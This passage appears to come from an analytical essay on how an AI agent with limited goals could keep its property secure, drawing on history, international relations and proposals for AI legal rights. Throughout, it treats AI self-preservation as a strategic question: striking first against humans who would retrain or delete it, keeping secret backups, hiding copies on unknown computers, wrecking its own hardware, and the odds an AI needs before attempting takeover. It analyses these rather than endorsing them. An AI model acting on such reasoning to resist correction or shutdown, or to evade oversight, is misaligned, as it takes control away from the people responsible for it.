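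The earlier examples assumed that an enforcer with 90 units of force would use all 90. If it will risk only 10 for a particular client, that client would keep half its property against a rival with 10, instead of 90%. An AI agent would therefore need to know how much its protector would risk for it, which is harder to observe than the protector's strength.

It's unclear whether Ukraine could have deterred Russia by keeping the missiles, since it would have had to take control of them from Moscow and then maintain them. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their weapons for the same assurances in separate memoranda, and Russia had invaded neither by the end of 2025. Because the assurances were the same, the difference probably has more to do with what Russia wanted from each country and how closely each was already tied to it.

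Ukraine survived mainly because of the army it had kept and the arms that others sent. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (September 2025) reported that an overwhelming number of UN members still rejected Russia's annexations, although the outrage had faded. CNAS (December 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that Russia would accept a settlement only on its own terms, and accused the American government of being ready to sell out Ukraine for a quick deal.

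### Counting the deaths of states

Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. By her count, roughly 43 states died between 1816 and 1945, or about one every three years, when there were about a third as many states as now. Each state's risk of dying was therefore about one in 200 per year. At the same risk, today's world would lose about one state every year. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, though around half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

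After 1945 it became very rare for one state to conquer another and end its existence, though North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, and then for more than thirty years no country tried to conquer another recognized country outright.

The definition measures independence, which isn't quite what a satiable agent cares about. Thasos would probably count as dead after its surrender, though its people went on farming, while Ukraine counts as alive despite losing cities and land. The definition also counts only a formal loss of independence. Hungary remained a state after the Soviet Union invaded in 1956, because the Soviets left its borders alone and replaced its government with one acceptable to Moscow. An AI agent could likewise keep its legal title to a data center while a stronger system decided what ran on it.

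In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, because it may later have no reason to keep the promise and nobody to force it to. Poland disappeared in this way between 1772 and 1795, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it. A buffer state that threatens nobody can still be a target, because taking it would make another state stronger. The same would be true of a satiable AI whose hardware lay within reach of two expansionist ones.

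### Why conquest became rare

Fazal attributes the change after 1945 mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced, though not consistently. Some states obey the norm because they have no territorial ambitions or find conquest unthinkable, and others because they want stability or fear punishment.

One side effect of this norm suggests that it took the place of self-defense. Fazal draws on the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that secure borders freed the rulers of weak states from having to guard against their neighbors. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army to defend his borders and could concentrate on taking wealth from his own country. Protecting states therefore sometimes harmed the people living in them.

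Schultz's *Holding the World Together* (2025) reviews several other explanations that give norms a smaller part. In an industrial economy, wealth depends less on land, and trade offers a cheaper way to get resources. Modern war, especially nuclear war, also does more damage than most territory is worth. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) adds that attempts at conquest continued but more often aimed at small, peripheral places such as islands. That pattern fits the explanation that war has become too destructive, because an attacker can take such places with little risk of war. A norm that forbade all conquest equally should have protected the islands too, unless enforcers cared less about them.

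How long the calm will last depends on which side is right. If conquest is rare because land has become less valuable, it should stay rare even without an enforcer, but if the United States has been preventing it, the calm depends on American policy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* credits American security commitments and warns that President Trump's threats against Canada, Denmark and others endanger the ban. Fazal fears that the norm will suffer a "death of a thousand cuts".

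Schultz is less alarmed. He estimates that in 2025, 80% of neighboring pairs of states had either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs, about 7%, had an active dispute that had involved military force in the previous two decades. Borders tend to become more stable with age, as people on both sides come to depend on them, but the claims of new AI agents would have no such history.

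In *How States Die* (2025), Lemke finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its risk of death, and that states that win wars don't survive longer either. He counts many more entities as states than Fazal does, including some that others never recognized. His findings seem to conflict with the contest formula, in which a stronger guard always keeps more. But strong states may get into fights with stronger enemies, which would hide the benefit of strength in the totals. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that the norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered death rates more for the wider group that Lemke calls territorial contenders than for sovereign states. If so, rules against conquest can help even those whose legal standing is in doubt, as that of AI agents would be.

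These counts show that small states could survive in large numbers after 1945, which they often failed to do before. Because none of the counts compares states that relied on a protector with similar states that armed themselves, they don't show that disarming was safe for any particular state.

### Conditions that differed

Costa Rica did best of the states discussed here, losing nothing even though it had no army and the fewest weapons. Mytilene had a navy but still lost its independence. Ukraine's army mattered so much because no protector would fight for the country. Weapons seem to have been most useful to states whose protectors were hostile or unwilling. A state that has disarmed can't rearm quickly, so it has to judge its protector's future intentions when it gives up its weapons.

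Athens gained a great deal by absorbing its allies. Their money paid its crews, their ships joined its fleet, and the Thasian mine helped finance the next campaign. Athens had an encompassing interest, a ruler's stake in what its subjects produce, which gave it a reason to tax its allies instead of ruining them, but no reason to let them go. Schultz cites research finding that European states that grew through war between 1490 and 1790 tended to keep growing, but notes that a state with limited aims may stop once it has what it wants. The United States could buy what Costa Rica produced, and taking it would have meant governing a resentful population. Computers don't resent a new owner, so an AI protector could seize its clients' hardware, as Athens seized the Thasian mine, much more easily than an army could occupy a country.

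Outside powers did little to restrain the protector in any of the three cases. Sparta was strong enough to check Athens, but it didn't defeat Athens and dissolve the League until 404 BC, about sixty years too late to help Thasos. Outsiders held back in Ukraine because Russia had nuclear weapons. In Central America in 1955, nobody could have restrained the United States. Costa Rica's safety from the United States therefore depended almost entirely on what the United States wanted, and satiable agents under a single dominant AI would be in the same position.

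## Human courts and property rights for AI systems

Human courts already protect the property of billions of people, and of companies, which are not people. If they also protected the property of satiable AIs, nobody would need to build a new protector.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed case for letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Their aim is to protect humans from AIs, and their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. But the rights would protect humans by giving AIs less to fear and more to lose, so the human state would act as an external enforcer that protects AIs.

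### Why both sides would attack

Under current law, an AI system belongs to whoever made it, and the owner may copy, alter or delete it. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what others will do, and have goals that differ at least partly from their owners'. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to act first. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, so the AI will be in conflict with everyone who might help the company as well as the company itself.

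Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

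If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If the AIs are peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order assumes that striking first is an advantage, that the winner takes whatever survives, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threats of punishment don't help in this game, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing left to lose.

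### A right not to be harmed

One remedy is to forbid humans to delete AIs or change their goals without good reason. Salib and Goldstein call this the wellbeing approach, because scholars who worry that AIs may soon be able to suffer have proposed similar rules. Like laws against cruelty to animals, it would rule out only the worst treatment, so owners could still make an AI work for them all day.

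In the example, the law transfers 1,500 units from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, which leaves humans with 3,500 and AIs with 1,500. The AIs obey because they would get only 1,000 by rebelling. Humans prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Oddly, this peace depends on the exploitation, because if humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could attack and collect 5,000.

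The arrangement is also fragile. It works only if AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, even though both sides still face the same dilemma.

The other weakness is credibility. Every unit that AIs receive under the right comes from humans, who would always gain by taking it back. If humans also expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can. AIs that foresee this will not believe humans' promise to respect the right, and both sides return to attacking.

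### From one confrontation to many trades

Contracts avoid this weakness because both parties gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each start with something worth 1 to them. If they trade honestly, each ends up with 3. Without a court, whoever cheats gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither trades. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, the cheat ends up with only 2, so both do better by trading honestly.

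Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computing time in return for work on a vaccine. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise anyone could take its earnings. If it had no right to sue for deliberate harm, its customers could threaten it instead of paying, so it needs that right too.

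A single trade brings each side only 3, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 5,000. But trade can continue indefinitely after the point where an attack, which can happen only once, would have ended it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

The calculation ignores discounting, so it values a gain in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, only increase the number of trades required. But with their numbers, if discounting were steep enough, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade has a fixed chance of being the last, the expected total gain is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only when the chance is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that allows at most about a 20% chance of the relationship ending in any year. Larger gains from trade would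 raise this limit, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous.

They also assume that nobody knows which trade will be the last, and that an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it strikes, so an attack wipes out its earlier earnings. The article's appendix shows how much this second assumption matters, using a three-round game in which honest trade earns each side 4 per round and a surprise attack earns 10. After two rounds each side has 8. One more trade brings this to 12, while an attack leaves the attacker with 10, so both sides keep trading. If the attacker kept its 8, it would finish with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and each would have reason to strike earlier to be first.

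Even in the best case, humans and AIs might still attack each other, because each side should attack if it expects the other to. Each therefore needs some assurance that the other won't. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights early would provide this assurance, because humans would be giving up something valuable to show that they meant to cooperate while they could still easily dominate AIs.

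The evidence from human history that trade promotes peace is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. However, people in these studies kept wanting more goods, which may not be true of satiable AIs.

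### The same game with a satiable AI

Suppose an AI needs 600 units in total to achieve its goals and has no use for more. Attacking peaceful humans would gain it nothing, because peace already gives it enough. Humans also have less reason to attack. Peace produces 6,000 units in the original game, so if the AI takes 600, humans get 5,400. A surprise attack would give them only 5,000, because fighting uses up 1,000. Peace is then stable without any trade, as long as each side expects it from the other. On these numbers, the same holds for any AI that needs less than 1,000 units.

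Even a bare right not to be harmed might be enough for this AI. In the example with 3,999 units to divide, humans could give it 600 and keep 3,399, which is more than the 3,000 they require. The AI would have everything it needed and would risk losing it by rebelling. The objection that kindness invites attack also no longer applies, since the AI doesn't want the 5,000.

However, humans would have to know that the AI's needs were small, and an expansionist AI would have good reason to pretend that its needs were small too. Attacking the AI would also have to use up a lot of humans' resources. Deleting an obedient AI from a company's servers uses almost none, so humans would end up with nearly 6,000 instead of 5,400. The more completely an AI disarms, the easier it is to rob, so a fully disarmed AI must rely on being useful.

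The AI would not stay useful to humans for long if it bought everything it needed and then stopped. At 3 units per trade, it would have the 600 units it needs after 200 trades. It would then have no reason to sell more work, so humans would gain nothing by leaving it alone and 600 units by confiscating its property. An expansionist AI does not have this problem because it never stops buying. Salib and Goldstein's example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and can always use more computing power.

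The same example explains why an AI might hire people who are worse than it at every task. An AI short of computing power could pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because its computing time is more valuable when used on primes. Similarly, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour. But she benefits from hiring him only while her time is scarce. If she wanted only $1,000 a week, she would have plenty of time to do her own taxes. A satiable AI with idle computers would likewise have little need for human labor, though it might still buy electricity, spare parts, backup storage and legal help.

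An AI with a recurring need is in a better position to keep its property secure than one with a one-time need. For example, an AI that wants to play a decent game of chess every day needs electricity every day, and could keep earning the money for it. It could also agree to pay a yearly tax, which would give the government a lasting interest in its survival. A satiable AI that wants secure property might therefore do better to rent what it needs than to buy it outright and retire.

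Secure property rights would make an AI with limited goals less likely to resist, if the AI trusted them. In Redwood Research's rough model, increasing the AI's confidence in its supply from 60% to 95% would raise the chance of success it needs before attempting a takeover from about 59% to 94%. But owning a computer and a bank account is worthless to an AI if someone else is allowed to delete it, so the AI would also need legal protection for itself, including the right to sue for harm.

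### Humans as judge and party

A human court that decides a dispute between a human and an AI is run by one of the two sides. It may still be fair in ordinary cases, as courts often are to foreigners. The greater danger is that a legislature could abolish AI property or tax it so heavily that nothing was left. Hobbes held that subjects have property rights against each other but not against the sovereign, and AIs without a vote would be in that position.

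Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose more in future trade than they could seize. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become meaningless, because that would end the trade that makes these companies and immigrants worth having. This is a good argument for protecting AIs that are still working, but it doesn't apply to one that has retired with its 600 units.

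It also treats humans as a single player who weighs all the costs. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company which shuts down an AI gets the whole benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. A government department can also gain from an action that harms the country as a whole. They quote a passage describing how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the entire wealth of the merchants it convicted and used it to find more victims. The king and nobility could do little to stop the seizures, even though they badly damaged Portuguese trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there.

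Salib and Goldstein also expect humans to take AI rights away in an emergency. They think that if some AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and legal rights would not stop them. They use this to argue that granting rights too early would do little harm. It also means that a satiable AI's property depends on the good behavior of every other AI, including expansionist ones it can't control.

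The duties that would come with the rights are another source of dependence. To keep AIs from becoming too strong, Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding them to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. AIs might also have to report how they use computing power and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Salib and Goldstein also think a right to copy oneself without oversight would be dangerous. A satiable AI would give up little that its goals require, but it would lose most means of defending itself, including secret backups. The authority holding its weights could also run or alter a copy of it at will.

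Ordinary legal procedure would still offer some protection. Salib and Goldstein note that judges rarely ignore written law, and that changing the law is slow and laborious. An AI with legal title would probably have some warning before losing it, and time to bargain or prepare for conflict, while an AI that is only somebody's property may have no warning.

### Whom would a court protect?

A court has to know who owns a bank account and who stole from it, which is difficult when an AI can make a thousand copies of itself, hand work to other systems and disappear a minute later. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense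 contractor's access point without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the access point.

Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every action in its name would need a digital signature made with the company's secret key. The AI that holds the main key could give others limited permissions. For example, one copy might be able to spend up to $100 while another could only read the network settings. The A-corp would be responsible for any action with a valid signature and would pay for any harm that action caused, so a court would not have to decide whether two copies were the same agent or how many copies there were.

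This would serve little purpose if an A-corp's AIs all wanted different things, since a fine might then fall on AIs that had done nothing wrong. Arbel and colleagues expect the companies to solve this problem themselves. An AI that gave the main key to another with different goals could lose everything, with no legal remedy. Suppose one copy is told to book a flight to Istanbul, and another to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare taxi prices but not spend any money. Companies that shared their keys carelessly would run out of money and computing power, leaving those whose AIs had compatible goals. This prediction is plausible, since ordinary companies fail for similar reasons, but the companies it describes do not yet exist.

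The scheme also relies on fines to influence AIs, because any AI needs resources to pursue its goals. Fines have less influence on a satiable AI with savings. If it needs 5 units and its company holds 50, it can lose 45 and still meet its goals, so a court would have to threaten the last 5 to deter it. But it would also have little to gain from most crimes.

An A-corp would protect property from outsiders but not from its human owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might prefer to reward its AIs by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. This argument again depends on the AI's usefulness, so it no longer applies once the AI stops working. An AI inside the company could not sue the company's owner or a rival keyholder, because the law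 would recognize only the company. If AIs owned A-corps themselves, they would not face this danger from human owners, but courts would have no human owner to hold responsible.

### The present law

According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties. An AI therefore cannot own property, and a contract it made in its own name would be unenforceable. An AI can manage property for companies and individuals, but they remain the owners.

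Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws explicitly denying legal personhood to AI, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognizing AI systems as legal persons, Fox News reports. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged it in a case that was still pending in June 2026. Further bills have followed, including one in Kentucky (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

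An Ohio bill, H.B. 469, goes further. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The leadership ban would also rule out the A-corp. A Missouri bill would likewise ban AI systems from owning property and holding corporate roles.

Supporters of such laws mainly worry that companies will escape liability for harm by blaming their software. Arbel and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they want every A-corp to have an identifiable human owner. The closest existing models for their proposal are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognize organizations that make decisions by software, though the laws were written with groups of human members in mind.

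None of the state laws and bills on AI personhood has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review, according to The Regulatory Review. Legislatures can still repeal the laws. But Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights before they become dangerous, to signal human intentions, and these states have so far signaled the opposite.

### What governments could do in 2026

Two events in June 2026 give some idea of how well governments could then protect or restrain AI systems. In the first, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

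A government that can miss a breach of its own system for three months would probably take at least as long to notice one AI stealing from another. The delay matters because an AI that has lost its computing power cannot file a claim three months later.

The second event was in the United States, where the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) discusses the Commerce Department's order and argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order had disclaimed one.

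The government could do this because Anthropic is a company with staff, offices and much to lose. The same order would have had no effect on an AI that had copied itself to computers nobody knew about. The order also took effect without the slow legal change that might warn a property-owning AI. A satiable AI that ran only on one of the withdrawn models and wanted to play chess every day could have missed 19 games through no fault of its own. Governments in 2026 therefore seem better able to cut off an AI that a known company runs than to protect one from theft.

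### The city ruled by mice

Better monitoring might solve the detection problem, but AIs may also become much more capable than the people who judge them. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice vote by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power.

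They argue that human courts would be in the same position as the mice. AIs that needed property rules could respect each other's property (a possibility the next section examines) without respecting ours. Similarly, a farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation among his neighbors as a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check that a promise was sincere, which humans could not do.

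Salib and Goldstein give the best reply. They argue that it matters whether an AI would gain by overthrowing humans, not only whether it could. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. By fighting, each side can expect to end up with 40% of the original resources, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. A stronger AI would demand a larger share, but it would still want to avoid the damage. Humans, unlike mice, can do great damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs far more than people. Humans can also sell things that AIs want, while mice have almost nothing to offer a city.

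This reply works for a wide range of AI abilities, but not for all of them. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to keep the peace if it could win quickly, with few resources and without risk, and had no use for human work. Human work could lose its value even sooner if the AI were short of something that people need to live. An AI short of energy would rather have the electricity that keeps its human workers alive than their labor. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to go far beyond the point at which humans have any leverage. If they are right, property rights would only delay a conflict. To keep AIs below that point, Salib and Goldstein mainly propose restricting what AIs may do with their wealth and making humans more capable. Both measures would have to keep pace with AI progress.

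Weak human courts are dangerous for a satiable AI even if it has no wish to exploit their weakness. If a resident in the story of the mice wanted only a small room and already had it, he would have no reason to overthrow the mice. But he would have to worry about the other residents, because the mice could not stop a stronger neighbor from taking the room.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that other A-corps would help defend the legal order against an AI that attacked it, since any that profited from its stability would have reason to do so. AIs would then supply most of the force behind the law. Human courts would still decide who owned what, but only as long as the AIs chose to enforce their decisions.

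## Property rights upheld by convention among AIs

If AIs did most of the law enforcement, they would need a reason to continue. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that they would want the law for themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares a future full of very capable robots to a country where someone chooses to retire. Retirees, who have few skills to sell, look for people they like, low prices and safety from theft. They needn't care much what the locals value as long as the locals obey the law. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their savings for a long time if robots keep the peace with them under the same law that the robots use among themselves.

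Hanson's argument was about protecting humans, but it also applies to a satiable AI that has earned what it needs and retired. Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade has little to offer such an AI, whereas Hanson's doesn't require the AI to be useful. It does require the robots to apply the same law to everyone, and he says little about why they wouldn't have separate laws for different groups. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argued that enforcing contracts that pay younger generations to keep certain loyalties would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs will always have benign values, though this leaves open who would enforce the contracts.

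### The fear of being next

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that people can make possession stable by a convention that all members of society enter into. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain that he disagreed with Hobbes, who thought only a state could make property secure. Hume's example is two people rowing a boat, who pull together although neither has promised the other anything. Unlike a rower who stops pulling, a thief gains by breaking the convention, so a convention about property needs something to deter theft even when the victim can't fight back.

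Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear losing their own property next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those who keep theirs find less to buy.

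Alaska is an easy case, though, because each robber would gain so little. Splitting $1 trillion among some 340 million other Americans gives each about $3,000. Someone who owns $300,000 should refuse the deal if it adds even a 1% chance of losing everything later.

Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of the two largest cities by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who grew the food, whereas taking the savings of an AI that no longer works wouldn't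 directly stop anyone from producing and would damage the economy only by frightening those who still work.

Assadi argues that AIs could be persuaded by this reasoning without sharing human instincts, because property isn't one of those instincts. Hunter-gatherer bands made skilled hunters share their meat, and ridiculed, shunned and occasionally murdered those who refused. Strong property rights came later, with large societies that needed them. This is a fair point, but it also means that people lived for most of their history under a convention of taking from the successful.

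He proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they would lose a great deal if property became insecure. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire humans. He also expects wages to give companies a commercial reason to align their AIs with human wishes, since a company could recover its training costs only from an AI willing to hand over some of its pay. A satiable AI could give up that pay with little loss to its goals.

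### Five agents and a precedent

Suppose five agents hold 20 units each. Four of them can seize the fifth's holdings without a fight and gain 5 each, which leaves each robber with 25. They break even if the theft sets a precedent that gives each robber a 20% chance of later losing its 25, since the expected loss is then 5. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 7.5 and they refrain. If everyone sees the victim as a special case and the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is 2.5 and they go ahead.

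This leaves out what a robber might gain from later robberies. Suppose a second robbery is certain to follow, and each of the four agents is equally likely to be the victim. Each agent then has a one in four chance of losing 25 and a three in four chance of gaining 8⅓. The expected loss and expected gain are both 6.25, so they cancel, and the 5 units from the first robbery remain as a net gain. The risk of being robbed next therefore deters an agent only if losses hurt it more than equal gains help it, or if robbery reduces the total the agents hold.

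Losing hurts a satiable agent more. If it needs 15 units and has 20, another 5 are worth nothing to it, while losing everything would be a disaster, so it should refuse to join the robbers if doing so carries any risk. An expansionist agent that values every unit equally doesn't have this reason to refuse, so only economic damage can deter it. If the fear of theft reduced the value of everyone's holdings by more than a fifth, each robber's 25 units would be worth less than its original 20 were, even if nobody ever robbed it. Russia's losses were far larger than that, but robbing one idle agent might cause far smaller losses.

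Robbers also have to find willing partners. Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to take the side of whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break the commitment must persuade a majority to switch at the same moment, and each agent they approach might report them. If one of the four refuses and defends the victim, three agents with 60 units face two with 40. If agents can use everything they own as force, the contest formula gives the robbers only a 60% chance of winning.

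Human societies are a poor test of whether convention alone protects the weak, because kindness protects them too. Grace suggests looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and members of hated minorities. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

### Leaving humans out

An agent's chance of being robbed next could be 30% or 10%, depending on where everyone expects the robbers to stop. Grace points out that a theft that follows an obvious boundary can look like a special case, so those outside the victim's group feel almost as safe as before. The boundary also makes the theft easier to organize, because each robber can expect others on the same side of it to join in.

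Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs could draw such a boundary around themselves. They imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless both want to trade. The agreement need not include humans, who would own most of the Earth but could do little to defend it. Humans never respected the property of dodos, they note, and until fairly recently didn't respect the property of people from other cultures. If humanity is the fifth agent in the example, the other four can take its 20 units with little fear, since none of them will ever be human.

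Assadi considers three conventions that might replace the present one. Property could belong only to AIs, only to agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only to a single superintelligent AI. In each case, AIs would switch if they gained more from the new convention than they lost by abandoning the old one.

He argues against an AIs-only convention on the grounds that most natural divisions of the world never lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or the need to keep a threat credible. He expects rival groups to contain both humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights would do the most to unite them against humans, as slavery united the enslaved people of Haiti, where the new ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804. Grace also warns against having separate laws for humans and robots, a distinction that American state laws make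 when they deny legal personhood to AI.

AIs might not need property rights if they could coordinate perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to inspect each other's minds, or to redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they can't safely reveal what they know or can't bind their future selves. Nobody, including the AI itself, can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its neural network. AIs built jointly to enforce agreements might help, but one party could hide a back door in them. He argues that as long as AIs have to predict each other's behavior from past behavior, a record of theft will count against an AI.

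He adds that unequal skill alone doesn't lead to robbery. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people with systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet it leaves his property alone. But both are subject to a state whose police would stop Amazon if it tried to rob him. The comparison therefore shows that very unequal parties can share a legal system, but not that a convention would protect the ice cream seller without an enforcer.

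Filan pressed Assadi on animals, which humans kill in enormous numbers. Assadi answered that animals don't respect each other's lives either, and that most people have never expected stronger beings to learn from their example. People who work on AI risk do think about such beings, and Filan believes that these people are vegetarian more often than others but that most of them still aren't. This suggests that expecting stronger successors does little to make the strong treat the weak better, though the evidence is weak because people who work on AI risk may doubt that AIs would copy their eating habits.

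### Where a weak satiable AI would stand

If the convention protected the property of AIs but not of humans, a satiable AI would be protected. It should worry more about a convention that excludes agents on other grounds, such as not doing useful work.

Assadi imagines three types of AI, A, B and C, in increasing order of capability. If they rob humans because humans are useless, type A will realize that better AIs will make it useless too, and that it will then have savings worth stealing. Types B and C can expect the same if AI progress continues. All three therefore have a reason to protect the property of a retired satiable AI.

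The argument fails for AIs that never expect to become obsolete. Filan supposed that AIs of this kind did 60% of the work. Assadi thought that the AIs doing the other 40% might strike, or at least demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could run copies of themselves on the computers they seized, which makes conquest more tempting for them than for humans. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing expropriation could destroy the data center they ran on. This form of self-defense takes few resources, since breaking one's own hardware is no harder when the attacker is stronger. But it would end the AI's pursuit of its own goals, and it wouldn't deter a rival that only wanted the AI gone.

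A boundary based on goals would be the worst kind for satiable AIs. An expansionist AI may someday become weak or obsolete, but it will never be content with 5 units, so if it and its peers rob only agents that leave resources idle, none of them need fear being next. In practice, the victim would often be weak and retired as well as satiable. Other agents couldn't be sure which trait had made it a target, so any that were weak or expected to retire would have some reason to object.

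Under the convention, an agent that owns little is also safer than one that hoards. If the fifth agent owns 5 units instead of 20, the robbers gain only 1.25 each, and a 6% chance of losing everything later is enough to deter them. When agents defend themselves instead, those that hoard are safer.

If every AI were satiable and resources were ample, the AIs might not need a property convention. Hume wrote in 1751 that nobody would have thought of property in a world where everyone had more than enough. A single expansionist AI would end this abundance, because it could use all the resources the others didn't.

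### What conquerors took

Assadi also argues from the history of conquest that the strong rarely took everything, even though they often had little to fear from their victims. The Spanish turned the Aztec royal family into nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

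These conquerors held back mainly because their subjects were useful to them. The Mongols got more from taxing people than from turning their land into pasture, and the Spanish found Mexico easier to run with the help of its old rulers. Olson's stationary bandit holds back for the same reason, since he has an "encompassing interest" in the output of the people he taxes. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether fear of setting a precedent would protect an AI that paid no taxes and did no work.

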